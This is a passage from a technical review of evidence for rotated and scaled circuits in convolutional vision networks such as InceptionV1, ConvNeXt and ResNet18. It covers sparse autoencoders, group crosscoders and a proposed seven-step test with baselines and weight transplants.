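The evidence for rotated circuits is much stronger. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen channels in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side of a point and coarse or smooth texture on the other, such as where an animal's fur meets a blurred background. To test them, the researchers drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, and varied the orientation of the boundary and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each channel responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the channels covered the full circle.

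The preference for a direction in these responses could come from inputs that are already directional, or from weights that create the direction by arranging inputs that have none. The expanded weights from conv2d2 favour the second explanation. All the detectors share the same two groups of strongest inputs, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse textures.

The researchers checked this with non-negative matrix factorisation, which summarises many inputs as a few weighted groups, called factors. They found a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor. Tests with synthetic textures confirmed that each factor responds mainly to frequency and largely ignores orientation. The article compares the spatial weights to a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. Here is an idealised grid for the high-frequency factor, with the version for a detector turned clockwise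 by 90 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1\\ 2 & 0 & -2\\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights for the low-frequency factor have nearly the same pattern with the signs reversed.

The rotated detectors are easier to compare than circle detectors of different sizes. They are in one layer and share their inputs, so there is no need to decide which input of one detector corresponds to which input of another. A quarter turn also maps the grid onto itself. Finally, the tests with rotated images provide evidence about the detectors' responses that does not depend on interpreting the weights. Olah and colleagues report no matching test for the circle detectors, which would involve resizing the same circle and recording every detector's response.

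The rotation evidence has limits too. The researchers compared the weight patterns by eye, and at least one input, channel 181 of conv2d2, has spatial structure that the two factors do not capture. The bottleneck before mixed3a forces many inputs through a few channels, which could also make the factors look cleaner than they are. The researchers acknowledge this, but they recovered similar factors in AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a version of ResNet-50, none of which has this bottleneck.

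InceptionV1 also has some larger high-low frequency detectors in mixed4a. The article does not analyse their weights, but if they combined coarser versions of both factors in the same arrangement, they would extend the family to scale as well as rotation.

#### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

Researchers have tested the rotated curve detectors even more thoroughly. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that activate one of the ten detectors in mixed3b and recorded how all ten responded. As one detector's response faded, the next one's grew. They then varied the orientation and radius of artificial curves independently. The family has angular gaps, which detectors for pairs of curves partly fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found more curve features that are not apparent in individual channels.

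*Curve Circuits* (2021), also by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, directly tests their interpretation of InceptionV1's weights. They set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1, and the resulting curve detectors approximated the originals' responses across a range of radii and orientations. In this algorithm, edge detectors combine into line and early curve detectors, which combine into the final curve detectors. At each step, the weights are positive along the tangent of the shape being built.

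Rohin Shah, summarising the study in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI research, says the circuit has about 50,000 parameters. Shah estimates that rotational symmetry reduces the amount to understand about 50-fold, and notes that the artificial detectors handle colour and texture less well than the originals. The reconstruction therefore shows that the repeated pattern is enough to produce the main behaviour, but not that it accounts for every weight.

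As another check on rotation, Olah and colleagues trained a network, roughly modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had 16 rotated copies by design. Its accuracy was very poor, but it learned counterparts of several of InceptionV1's rotated families, including curve, fur and boundary detectors. This suggests that the families reflect a real symmetry and not just the way researchers grouped the channels. The article reports no hand-built circuit or purpose-built network for scale.

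### Filters of several widths in depthwise networks

In an ordinary convolution, the same weights detect spatial patterns and mix channels. Depthwise-separable networks split these tasks. A depthwise convolution applies one spatial filter to each channel, and a pointwise convolution then takes weighted sums of the channels at each position. ConvNeXt, one of the classifiers in the earlier accuracy tests, works this way. Its depthwise filters all cover 7 × 7 positions, so researchers can compare their shapes across layers.

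Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues propose in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025) that such filters converge on a general set, regardless of layer, task or architecture. Babaiee and colleagues reduce the set to eight filters in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025). They trained a network to compress each filter into a single number, generated 50 candidate filters from evenly spaced numbers, and repeatedly discarded the candidate that mattered least for accuracy. A second search around the best ten left eight. To test a set, they replaced every depthwise filter in a trained network with ax + b, where x is a filter from the set and a and b are the best-fitting constants. The table gives ImageNet accuracy without retraining.

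| Depthwise filters | ConvNeXt V2 Tiny (%) | ConvNeXt V2 Huge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original (6,624 in Tiny; 49,632 in Huge) | 83.0 | 86.3 |
| 50 evenly spaced candidates | 75.4 | 84.0 |
| 10 evenly spaced candidates | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 selected filters | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| 8 random filters | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The collapse with random filters is limited evidence, because ten realistic filters fail almost as badly if the set lacks a shape the network needs. Babaiee and colleagues got a more impressive result when they trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny from scratch with the eight filters frozen. It reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for ordinary training. A network evidently does not need many filter widths to classify photographs well.

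In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) measured the shapes of the eight filters and fitted formulas to them. Filters 1 to 6 resemble first derivatives of a Gaussian, which respond to edges. Filters 1 to 4 are narrow and sit roughly half a pixel off-centre, while filters 5 and 6 are wider and centred. Filter 7 sharpens the image and filter 8 blurs it. Replacing all eight with idealised versions gave almost the same ImageNet accuracy.

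If the wide edge filters were enlarged copies of the narrow ones, they would be wider by the same factor in both directions. Lindeberg and colleagues measure spread as a variance that gives less weight to noise at the filter's margins. The square roots of the ratios between their variances give these factors:

| Wide filter compared with narrow filter | Along the direction of brightness change | At right angles to it |
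|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 1.92 | 1.38 |
| 5 and 4 | 1.67 | 1.89 |
| 6 and 1 | 1.80 | 1.33 |
| 6 and 3 | 1.67 | 1.25 |

Filters 5 and 4 come closest to a uniform enlargement. The pixel grid distorts filters this narrow, so the differences do not rule out approximate copies. But they show that two filters of the same general type need not be scaled versions of each other.

#### Why matching filters are not enough

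Even two filters that matched exactly after rescaling would not necessarily form scaled circuits, because their inputs matter too. Suppose one filter blurs its input with variance t and another with variance 4t, so the second is twice as wide. If both act on a channel that has already blurred the image with variance t, the total variances are 2t and 5t. The second detector is then only √2.5 ≈ 1.58 times as wide as the first when measured on the image.

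The first layer is an exception because its input is the image itself, so enlarging a filter there gives a detector for a larger version of the same pattern. Olah and colleagues point to first-layer filters in a version of InceptionV1 that look alike except for rotation, scale and hue.

Beyond the first layer, one circuit is a copy of another only if both their filters and their pointwise weights match. In a network with only eight frozen filters, every circuit uses those filters, including the circuits for dogs and for bicycles. Finding the same filter in two circuits is therefore almost no evidence that one is a copy of the other.

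An experiment in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* supports the same conclusion. Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvNeXt Tiny on ImageNet's man-made objects, froze its depthwise filters and trained the other weights on natural objects. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as for a network trained only on natural objects. When they shuffled the filters randomly across layers before training the other weights, accuracy was 86.2%. The rest of the network can adapt to almost any placement of the filters, so much of what distinguishes one circuit from another must lie in the pointwise weights. Neither paper by Babaiee and colleagues compares those weights between detectors of different sizes.

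Recurring filters could still be part of scaled circuitry. ConvNeXt halves its grid resolution three times after the initial layer, so its four stages have grid spacings of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. The same 7 × 7 filter shape therefore covers a different size in the image at each stage, as in the stride case of the scaled-weight rule. But a circuit in one stage can be a scaled copy of a circuit in the previous stage only if its input channels are also scaled copies and its pointwise weights connect them in the same way.

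## Features spread over several channels

Channel-by-channel tests assume that every feature has a channel to itself. Under superposition, each feature instead has a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across channels, so a layer can store more features than it has channels. If z lists the strengths of n features and y the activations of m channels, then

$$y = Az, \qquad m < n,$$

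and each column of A is one feature's direction.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small ReLU networks store extra features this way when the features are sparse (absent from most inputs). The directions cannot all be at right angles, so features interfere with one another, but this does little harm if they rarely occur together. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) cites a signal processing result that n features can be recovered exactly from a number of channels proportional to k ln(n/k), if at most k features are active at once and their directions are suitably spread out. For 1,000 features with 10 active at once, k ln(n/k) is about 46.

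Superposition is hard to confirm in real networks because nobody has a list of their true features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still calls it a hypothesis for large language models.

### Three patterns in two channels

Suppose two channels store three features: small dots, the same dots at double size, and fine stripes.

| Pattern | Channel 1 (a₁) | Channel 2 (a₂) | ReLU(3a₁ + 4a₂ − 4) |
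|---|---|---|---|
| Small dots | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Large dots | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Fine stripes | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The large dots have their own direction, (0.6, 0.8), and the last column shows that a later unit can pick them out. Labelling each channel by its preferred pattern misses this, because it gives one detector for small dots and one for fine stripes, with no scaled copy.

Conversely, channel 2 could pass Longon's criteria for ResNet18 without being scale invariant, because it responds almost equally to fine stripes and large dots.

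The example also shows why sparsity matters. If small dots and fine stripes appear together, the channel values are (1, 1) and the later unit outputs 3, even though there are no large dots.

A fitted linear map can also fail. Suppose that enlarging the image turns small dots into large ones, and that the layer has no features for the enlarged versions of the other two patterns. A linear map must then send (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) to (0, 0). It therefore predicts (0.36, 0.48) for large dots, but the true result is (0, 0). No linear map on the two channels can reproduce this change, even though the change is linear in the three features.

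### Effects on measures of similarity

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate how superposition limits one-to-one matching between the units of two networks. If a unit in one network represents a single feature and its best match in the other mixes n features equally, their correlation is at most 1/√n (0.58 for three features), assuming uncorrelated features of equal variance. The same limit would apply to matching channels before and after rescaling, so a low best-match correlation does not rule out a scaled copy.

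Liu and colleagues show that CKA has a similar problem. If two networks represent the same n features in m channels, but along random and unrelated directions, their CKA score is roughly m/(m + n). With 1,000 features in 100 channels, that is 0.09. In their simulations, two networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than two heavily compressed networks that shared all of them.

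The same calculation applies to one network before and after rescaling. If rescaling moves every feature's activity to a scaled copy of that feature, and the copies' directions are random, CKA is again about m/(m + n). This value could be mistaken for a sign of lost information even though the network has a complete family of scaled copies.

It is unclear how much this matters for ResNet18. Longon and colleagues trained two ResNet50s from different random starting weights and compared them by matching their channels, then by matching features extracted by sparse autoencoders. The extracted features matched better than the channels in a late layer but worse in an intermediate one. Longon and colleagues suggest that intermediate features may already be fairly well separated, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits. Most of the channels that passed Longon's criteria are also in intermediate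 blocks, though in a different network.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns a dictionary of directions from a layer's activations. It approximates each activation vector x as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature i and $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is its strength. There are usually more features than channels. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features, so the autoencoder favours explanations with few of them. In the dot example, it could explain the reading (0.6, 0.8) as large dots with strength 1, or as small dots with strength 0.6 plus stripes with strength 0.8. The totals are 1.0 and 1.4, so the penalty favours large dots.

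Gorton applied this method to the first five layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. For the branch of layer mixed3b with 5 × 5 filters, the dictionary had eight times as many features as the branch had channels. Gorton tested the features on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them.

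The autoencoder also split channel 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The channel's three main components were a detector for each orientation and a leftover detector that responded to both. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the leftover feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger, which suggests that the channel was mixing separate features. The same test would suit a channel that seems to prefer one pattern at two sizes.

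Gorton presents these results as examples and does not measure how typical they are. Limiting the dictionary to one branch was also a drawback. In a later experiment on the whole of mixed3b, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5 × 5 branch.

The number of features in a dictionary can also be misleading. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used blocks of directions, rather than single directions, as the basic unit. One block of 16 directions in InceptionV1 was active for curves of every orientation and reconstructed the whole family. Fel and colleagues conclude that the network represents orientation as a continuum, which ordinary autoencoders split into separate features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found a similar effect with artificial data. Autoencoders trained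 on points around a circle could slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with more features, each active on a smaller part of it. If a network represents size as a continuum, the number of "scaled copies" an autoencoder finds may depend on the size of its dictionary.

### Group crosscoders

An ordinary autoencoder does not indicate which features are transformed versions of one another. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, builds that comparison into the training. The paper uses mixed3b and 32 transformations: 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, each with and without a mirror reflection. The procedure is as follows:

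1. Run InceptionV1 on an ImageNet photograph and choose ten grid positions, favouring those with strong activations and avoiding the edges.
2. Transform the photograph in all 32 ways, run the network on each version and record the activations at the corresponding positions.
3. Train an encoder that receives only the activations for the original photograph, and a decoder that predicts the activations for all 32 versions. Each feature then has 32 blocks of decoder weights, one per transformation.
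4. Compare features by rearranging the blocks. Rotation moves them around a circle, and the similarity of two features is the highest cosine similarity over all 32 rearrangements.

The features formed clusters that largely corresponded to families researchers had already proposed, such as curves and boundaries. The method also showed the symmetry of individual features. The blocks of a curve feature matched again only after a full turn, while those of a line feature also matched after a half turn.

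Gorton reports that the clusters were clearer than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but the comparison used a different similarity measure for each model. The crosscoder's measure takes the best of 32 rearrangements, so rotated copies count as similar by definition. For the ordinary autoencoder, Gorton used plain cosine similarity, which treats rotated copies as different.

### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

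Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the effect of rotation with a single matrix. If ψ(x) is a layer's activation vector for image x and g is a quarter turn, they look for an M such that

$$\psi(g^p x) \approx M^p\, \psi(x)$$

for every number of turns p. Because one matrix must account for one, two and three turns, this is a stricter requirement than fitting a separate map for each.

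The first test used two small image-compressing networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on artificial images with a shape in each quarter. The learned matrix M explained 98.7% of the variance in the activations for rotated images. With M set to the identity, which means assuming no change, the figure was 5% for the convolutional network and 49% for the fully connected one.

An expanded version of the work repeats the test and adds larger pretrained networks. The table shows R² for quarter turns.

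| Network and images | Learned matrix | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 |
| Small fully connected network, shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| ConvNeXt, galaxies | 0.942 | 0.908 |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 0.883 | 0.777 |

A high R² alone is weak evidence of a learned transformation, since the identity already gives an R² of 0.95 for the vision transformer on shapes. The learned matrix removes about 60% of the error the identity leaves in that case, and 99% for the small convolutional network.

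Erdogan and Lucic then built the matrix into a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder converts the activations for any rotated version of an image into those for a standard orientation, and $M^p$ rotates the result back to the original orientation. They tested its features on 180 yes-or-no questions about whether a shape was present, where it was and which way it faced. Probes trained on its reconstructions generally did better than probes trained on those of ordinary autoencoders. In one setting from the expanded version, the F1 score (1 is perfect) rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for detecting a shape and from 0.55 to 0.77 for detecting one in a particular orientation.

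The larger gain may be partly an artefact, because the formula uses the true rotation p, which ordinary autoencoders do not receive. The autoencoder's own features are trained to ignore orientation, so much of the orientation information in its reconstructions could come from p.

Autoencoders with better probing results did not always reconstruct activations better. In the first version, the equivariant autoencoder generally had a worse trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. In the expanded version, it reconstructed the small networks' activations better than ordinary autoencoders of the same size, but usually did worse on the larger networks.

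### Does the training impose the symmetry?

A group crosscoder gives every feature 32 blocks whether or not the network has 32 related directions. Even if the network's responses to rotated photographs were unrelated to its responses to the originals, training would still fill the blocks, for instance with average activations. A complete family in the dictionary is therefore not evidence of a complete family in the network.

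A line feature's blocks match after a half turn, while a curve feature's do not. Nothing in the training forces this difference. But a line also looks the same after a half turn in the raw pixels, so the difference does not show that the network learned a symmetry.

Comparisons between networks have a similar difficulty. Liu and colleagues found that, for most pairs of pretrained vision networks and layers they tested, one network's autoencoder features predicted the other network's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. But they had trained the autoencoders jointly, so that each network's features also had to reconstruct the other's activations, and part of the improvement may come from that training.

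Several controls would help to separate a symmetry in the network from one in the method:

- **Separate training.** Train an ordinary autoencoder on untransformed images, then check whether one feature's responses to transformed images match another's responses to the originals. Gorton describes this approach in an appendix, without results. It cannot impose a link between features, because the training never includes transformed pairs.
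- **Shuffled pairs.** Retrain the crosscoder with each original matched to the transformed version of a different photograph. The real pairs should give much better predictions on new photographs.
- **Random weights.** Repeat the analysis on an untrained network and on raw pixels, which would reveal symmetries that come from the images alone. Longon and colleagues used a related control, comparing trained autoencoders with randomly initialised ones to allow for the effects of extra dimensions and sparsity.
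- **Unseen transformations.** Fit M to one and two quarter turns, then test it on three.

### Adapting the tools to scale

Longon suggests adapting the group crosscoder to find scale-equivariant features that ResNet18 combines in its residual sums, and Gorton also mentions scaling as a possible extension. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt.

The first change would be to include several layers, since scaled copies of a feature are often in different layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers, which a dictionary trained on a single layer could miss. Crosscoders were originally designed to link layers, so the decoder could have one block for each combination of layer and scale.

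In ResNet18, this would allow us to test Longon's hypothesis without depending on single channels. The dictionary would cover In and Pre at each image size. If a feature's direction in In for the original image matches its direction in Pre for the enlarged image, the residual sum adds the two versions along the same direction. If the directions differ, Post may still contain both versions, but as separate features.

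Comparing features would also need a new rule, because sizes do not wrap around from largest to smallest. With five image sizes, shifting one feature's blocks by two steps leaves only three pairs to compare, and shifting them by four leaves one. High similarity by chance is more likely with fewer pairs, so taking the best match over all shifts would favour large shifts. Each shift would therefore need its own baseline from unrelated features.

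Shrinking the image creates a further problem because the encoder receives activations from only one grid position. When an image shrinks by half, a neuron's receptive field covers a region of the original scene twice as wide as before. Most of that region lies outside the receptive field of the encoder's input, so even a perfectly equivariant network would seem unpredictable. Giving the encoder activations from neighbouring positions as well would reduce this error.

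Loss of detail is a more fundamental problem for the equivariant autoencoder, which converts every version of an image to a standard version and back again. Shrinking an image removes detail, which the first step must restore if the standard version is the largest, or the second step if it is the smallest. The method could therefore work only if it were limited to features that depend on detail present at every size, or if it ran in one direction, using a matrix to predict the activations for smaller images from those for larger ones.

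## What evidence would establish scaled circuitry

Longon's claim that scaled features must have scaled circuitry is about weights, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have tested it on those of ResNet18. A test needs a more exact statement of the claim. Let a be a detector for a small pattern, and T(a) the supposed detector for the same pattern enlarged by s. Olah and colleagues express the symmetry of equivariant circuits as

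$$W_{k \to a} = W_{T(k) \to T(a)},$$

where k is any channel that feeds a, and T(k) is its transformed copy. For changes of size, the two sides are equal only after an adjustment for scale and grid spacing. The claim then has four parts, all with the same s:

1. T(a) responds to an enlarged image as a responds to the original.
2. Every channel k with a substantial weight to a has a partner T(k) that is a scaled copy of it.
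3. After the adjustment, the weights from the partners to T(a) match the weights to a.
4. They match more closely than the weights of unrelated detectors in the same network do.

A claim of scaled circuitry should also specify how many layers the match covers. Two detectors can have matching connections from the previous layer even if the network builds that layer's features in quite different ways. A match through every layer down to the image is therefore a much stronger result than a match across one layer.

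Four other explanations can produce similar observations:

| Rival explanation | Prediction if the rival is true | Prediction if the circuits are scaled copies |
|---|---|---|
| The large detector pools the outputs of small ones | Switching off the small detector removes most of the large detector's response | The large detector still responds |
| One channel contains two unrelated features | Enlarging the pattern that one feature prefers barely activates the other | Enlarging any pattern moves the response from one to the other |
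| The response tracks area or blur | Repeating the pattern at its original size, or blurring it, raises the response as much as enlarging it | Neither raises the response as much |
| The weights differ but act alike | The responses match, but the weights match no better than those of unrelated detectors | Both match |

### A seven-step test

The protocol below is new as a whole, but researchers have carried out parts of it, mostly for shifts and rotations. For scale, the closest precedent is Olah and colleagues' comparison of circle circuits in InceptionV1, which they made by eye and without a baseline.

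#### 1. Measure responses at many sizes

Take a few hundred photographs that activate either detector, resize each to 17 sizes between a quarter and four times the original, and record both responses. Let $R_a(i, \sigma)$ be the response of a to photograph i at relative size σ. If T(a) is a scaled copy of a, then

$$R_{T(a)}(i, \sigma) = R_a(i, \sigma/s).$$

On a logarithmic size axis, the curve for T(a) is the curve for a shifted by log s. For example, the curves for ring detectors A and B are shifted from each other by one doubling in size.

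The shift between the two curves matters more than the position of either peak. Tripp found that a unit's preferred size usually depends on the shape, so the peaks may move between photographs. The shift between scaled copies should stay the same. If it is estimated separately for each photograph, the estimates would cluster around log s for scaled copies and scatter widely for unrelated features. The controls for area and blur also belong in this step.

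#### 2. Match the inputs

The test pairs each channel that feeds a with the channel feeding T(a) whose responses to enlarged photographs match it best. This pairing must use responses only, because researchers who also looked at the weights to a and T(a) could create the similarity they want to test. Even among 128 random 3 × 3 kernels, the best match for a given kernel typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.76.

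The inputs of the two circuits may not pair one-to-one. If the circuits divide a continuous family at different orientations, as could happen with the curves that Fel and colleagues studied, no input of one exactly matches an input of the other. In that case, one can fit a matrix $P$ that predicts the large circuit's inputs $x'$ from the small circuit's inputs $x$, so that $x' \approx Px$. If the small detector computes $w^\top x$ and the large one computes $w'^\top x'$, one can then compare $w$ with $P^\top w'$. The photographs used to fit $P$ should not appear in later tests.

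#### 3. Resample the weights and compare them

Let h and h′ be the spacings, in image pixels, of the grids that feed a and T(a). Counted in grid cells, the scaled-weight rule becomes

$$W'[m] = \frac{1}{\rho^2}\, W[m/\rho], \qquad \rho = \frac{s\,h}{h'}.$$

If s = 2 and the second grid is twice as coarse, ρ = 1 and the kernels should be identical.

The factor 1/ρ² keeps the response strength constant. *FlexiViT* (2022) shows that doubling the width of both an image patch and its weights by bilinear interpolation makes the response about four times as large. *Fast Training of Convolutional Neural Networks via Kernel Rescaling* (2016) corrects for this with the same factor and leaves the biases unchanged. Multiplying all the weights by a common factor doesn't change their cosine similarity, but the factor would be needed if the weights were later transplanted.

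Interpolation can also change what a kernel detects. The weights of the spot detector in the section on mathematics sum to zero, so it ignores uniform brightness. Bilinear resampling with ρ = 1.5 gives weights that sum to about 2.8, so the new kernel would respond to uniform brightness. *FlexiViT* avoids such errors by finding the weights that best preserve the responses to resized inputs. Any resampling method can be checked with the test in *Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), which measures how far a rescaled filter's response to a rescaled image differs from the original response after rescaling, and includes the unchanged filter for comparison.

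For a simple edge kernel, bilinear resampling is good enough to illustrate the comparison. Suppose the two detectors read grids with the same spacing and s = 1.5, so ρ = 1.5:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1\\ 2 & 0 & -2\\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; 0.2 \times \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & -1 & -1\\ 2 & 2 & 0 & -2 & -2\\ 3 & 3 & 0 & -3 & -3\\ 2 & 2 & 0 & -2 & -2\\ 1 & 1 & 0 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

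Suppose the large detector has this kernel, found by multiplying through two 3 × 3 layers:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 & -1 & -1\\ 2 & 3 & 0 & -3 & -2\\ 2 & 3 & 1 & -3 & -3\\ 2 & 2 & 0 & -2 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & 0 & -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table compares this candidate and two other kernels with the small detector's kernel. The plain gradient has the weights 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 in every row.

| Large kernel | Cosine similarity without resampling | Cosine similarity after resampling |
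|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Plain gradient | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Candidate with rows and columns swapped | 0.00 | 0.04 |

A real detector has many input channels, so the comparison should join all their kernels into one vector of weights. It then covers the relative strengths of the inputs as well as the shape of each kernel.

#### 4. Compare with baselines

The baseline for the candidate's score of 0.96 has to come from trained kernels with the same general shape. Random weights are too weak a comparison. Cosine similarity between two lists of 25 independent random weights averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but the plain gradient scores 0.88 even though it shares only a change from left to right with the small detector. Adding kernels of every orientation would pull the baseline towards zero and make the candidate look better than it is.

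Some earlier comparisons used the easier baseline of filters drawn at random. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes a score for how well one filter matches another after a shift. Earlier work had used this score to show that AlexNet and VGG-16 contain many highly correlated filters compared with that baseline. This shows that trained filters resemble one another, but not that any two of them are copies. Babaiee and colleagues found networks in which eight patterns can stand in for thousands of depthwise filters. In such networks, even unrelated detectors will often have similar kernels.

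A second baseline keeps every kernel but assigns it to the wrong input channel. This tests whether the match depends on the pairing of features or only on kernel shapes. The test needs enough input channels, because five allow only 120 pairings, which limits the smallest possible p-value to 1/120.

An untrained network is a useful baseline for responses but a weak one for weights, because random weights rarely match anything. Sun measured how regularly networks' features change as the hue of an object changes, and the untrained network scored higher than the trained one (0.976 against 0.868). Much of the regularity therefore came from the images and the architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar problem with a language model that had random weights. Its activations showed nominally significant correlations with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences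 when there was no correction for the number of comparisons. The paper also suggests less drastic baselines, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained network.

A higher raw score can reflect less structure if most of it comes from the baseline. In *Structure is in the zoom*, Amin (2026) studied how quickly the number of dimensions that neural activity occupies grows as one adds more data. In one recording from mouse visual cortex, the growth exponent was 0.346 when Amin added neighbouring neurons and 0.305 when adding stimulus directions. Random subsets of the same sizes gave 0.342 for neurons and 0.065 for stimulus directions. The baseline therefore accounted for almost all of the neuron exponent but only about a fifth of the stimulus exponent.

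The number of comparisons matters too. If 12 of 1,000 unrelated kernel pairs with the right general shape score at least 0.96, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) = 0.013.

| Comparisons | Threshold for p (0.05 divided by the number) | Does the candidate pass? |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, chosen in advance | 0.05 | Yes |
| The 23 channels that passed Longon's criteria in block 2.1 | 0.0022 | No |
| All 128 × 128 combinations of In and Pre channels | 0.000003 | No |

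A search through all 16,384 combinations would find about 213 unrelated pairs that do as well as the candidate. Longon's hypothesis helps because it specifically pairs channel c of In with channel c of Pre.

#### 5. Check the test on known copies and impostors

A negative result is informative only if the test can find scaled circuits that exist. *Scale Equivariance Improves Siamese Tracking* (2020) describes a way to build them by copying the kernels of an ordinary pretrained network into the smallest scale of a scale-equivariant network and setting all connections between scales to zero. The result is several separate, parallel networks that differ only in filter size. *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* (2021) describes another known case, in which one set of filters runs on several resized copies of an image. This is equivalent to running rescaled filters on the original image.

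Researchers could then make these copies harder to detect by adding noise to the weights, mixing the channels or training each copy further on its own. The test's sensitivity limit is the point at which it starts to miss them.

The test should also reject impostors, one for each rival explanation:

- a large detector that pools the outputs of a small one
- a channel that adds a dot detector to an unrelated stripe detector
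- a detector whose response depends only on the area of a texture
- a new set of layers, trained from random weights to imitate the large detector's responses.

The last imitation is the hardest to rule out, because its responses could match on nearly every photograph. If it scores as well as a real copy in the weight comparison, either the score is too lenient or training leads to the same weights from different starting points. Comparing several imitations with one another would help distinguish these cases.

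Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a control of this kind for language models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They trained small transformers on a task in which one cue called for copying from the prompt and another for recalling a memorised answer. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the researchers' method for comparing circuits detected the difference.

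#### 6. Transplant the weights and cut the paths

Similar weights may still serve different functions. Sun found that a random map could score higher on a geometric measure than a correctly fitted map, yet destroy the network's behaviour. The direct test of matching weights is to replace the weights into T(a) with the resampled weights into a, connected to the paired inputs, and leave everything else unchanged.

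The network must not be retrained after the swap, because Babaiee and colleagues found that training the other weights can make up for shuffled filters. A transplant followed by retraining would therefore prove little. Retraining cannot make up for every change, however. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) reports that networks whose first three or more layers had random, frozen weights performed near chance even after the other layers were trained.

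A successful transplant should preserve the size-tuning curve of T(a). One channel usually has little effect on accuracy, so accuracy is a better measure for a group of channels. A suitable score is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy after transplant} - \text{accuracy after ablation}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after ablation}}.$$

Suppose ablating 23 channels lowers a network's accuracy from 70% to 67%. If resampled weights bring it back to 69.4%, they recover 0.8 of the lost accuracy. If weights from unrelated detectors bring it to 67.3%, they recover 0.1, and the difference is evidence of a real match.

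A failed transplant needs its own control. Resampling T(a)'s weights to the smaller size and back, then reinserting them, shows how much damage resampling does by itself. ResNet18 may also be unusually sensitive to transplants. When Babaiee and colleagues moved all the convolutional layers of a network trained on man-made objects into one for natural objects, and trained only the remaining layers, ResNet50 kept 92.5% of its accuracy, while ResNet18 kept substantially less.

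This step should also include the experiment proposed earlier, which removes In's or Pre's contribution before the residual sum. In the ring example, removing A from the sum lowers the response to the 4-pixel ring from 1.2 to 0.2, but lowers the response to the 8-pixel ring only from 1.2 to 1.0.

The cut must affect one connection at a time, because In also feeds the convolutions that compute Pre. To test for pooling, researchers would instead keep channel c's path into the sum and cut its path into the convolutions. Makou and colleagues found that this precision matters, because keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only those in the circuit, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

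#### 7. Repeat with other networks

One positive result would show that training can produce scaled circuitry, but not that it usually does. To show that, researchers would need to train the same architecture from several random starting points, repeat the whole search each time and report how many networks pass. Testing other architectures, with and without residual sums, would show whether the result depends on the architecture.

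Varying the training images could reveal what causes scaled circuitry. *Learning in the Machine* (2019) did this with shifts, using a network that could learn a different filter at every position. The filters became more alike as the training images shifted more, and they diverged without shifts. *Resolution learning in deep convolutional networks using scale-space theory* (2021) trained a small network with adjustable filter widths on digits resized by factors of 1, 1.5 and 2. The widths increased with the size of the digits, but not in exact proportion, because sampling an image and then resizing it gives a different result from resizing it first.

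One could test for scaled circuitry by training several ResNet18s with increasingly wide ranges of crop size and checking whether the weight similarity rises. Photographs already contain objects at many sizes, so the increase might be small even if variation in size causes the similarity.

### One channel in ResNet18

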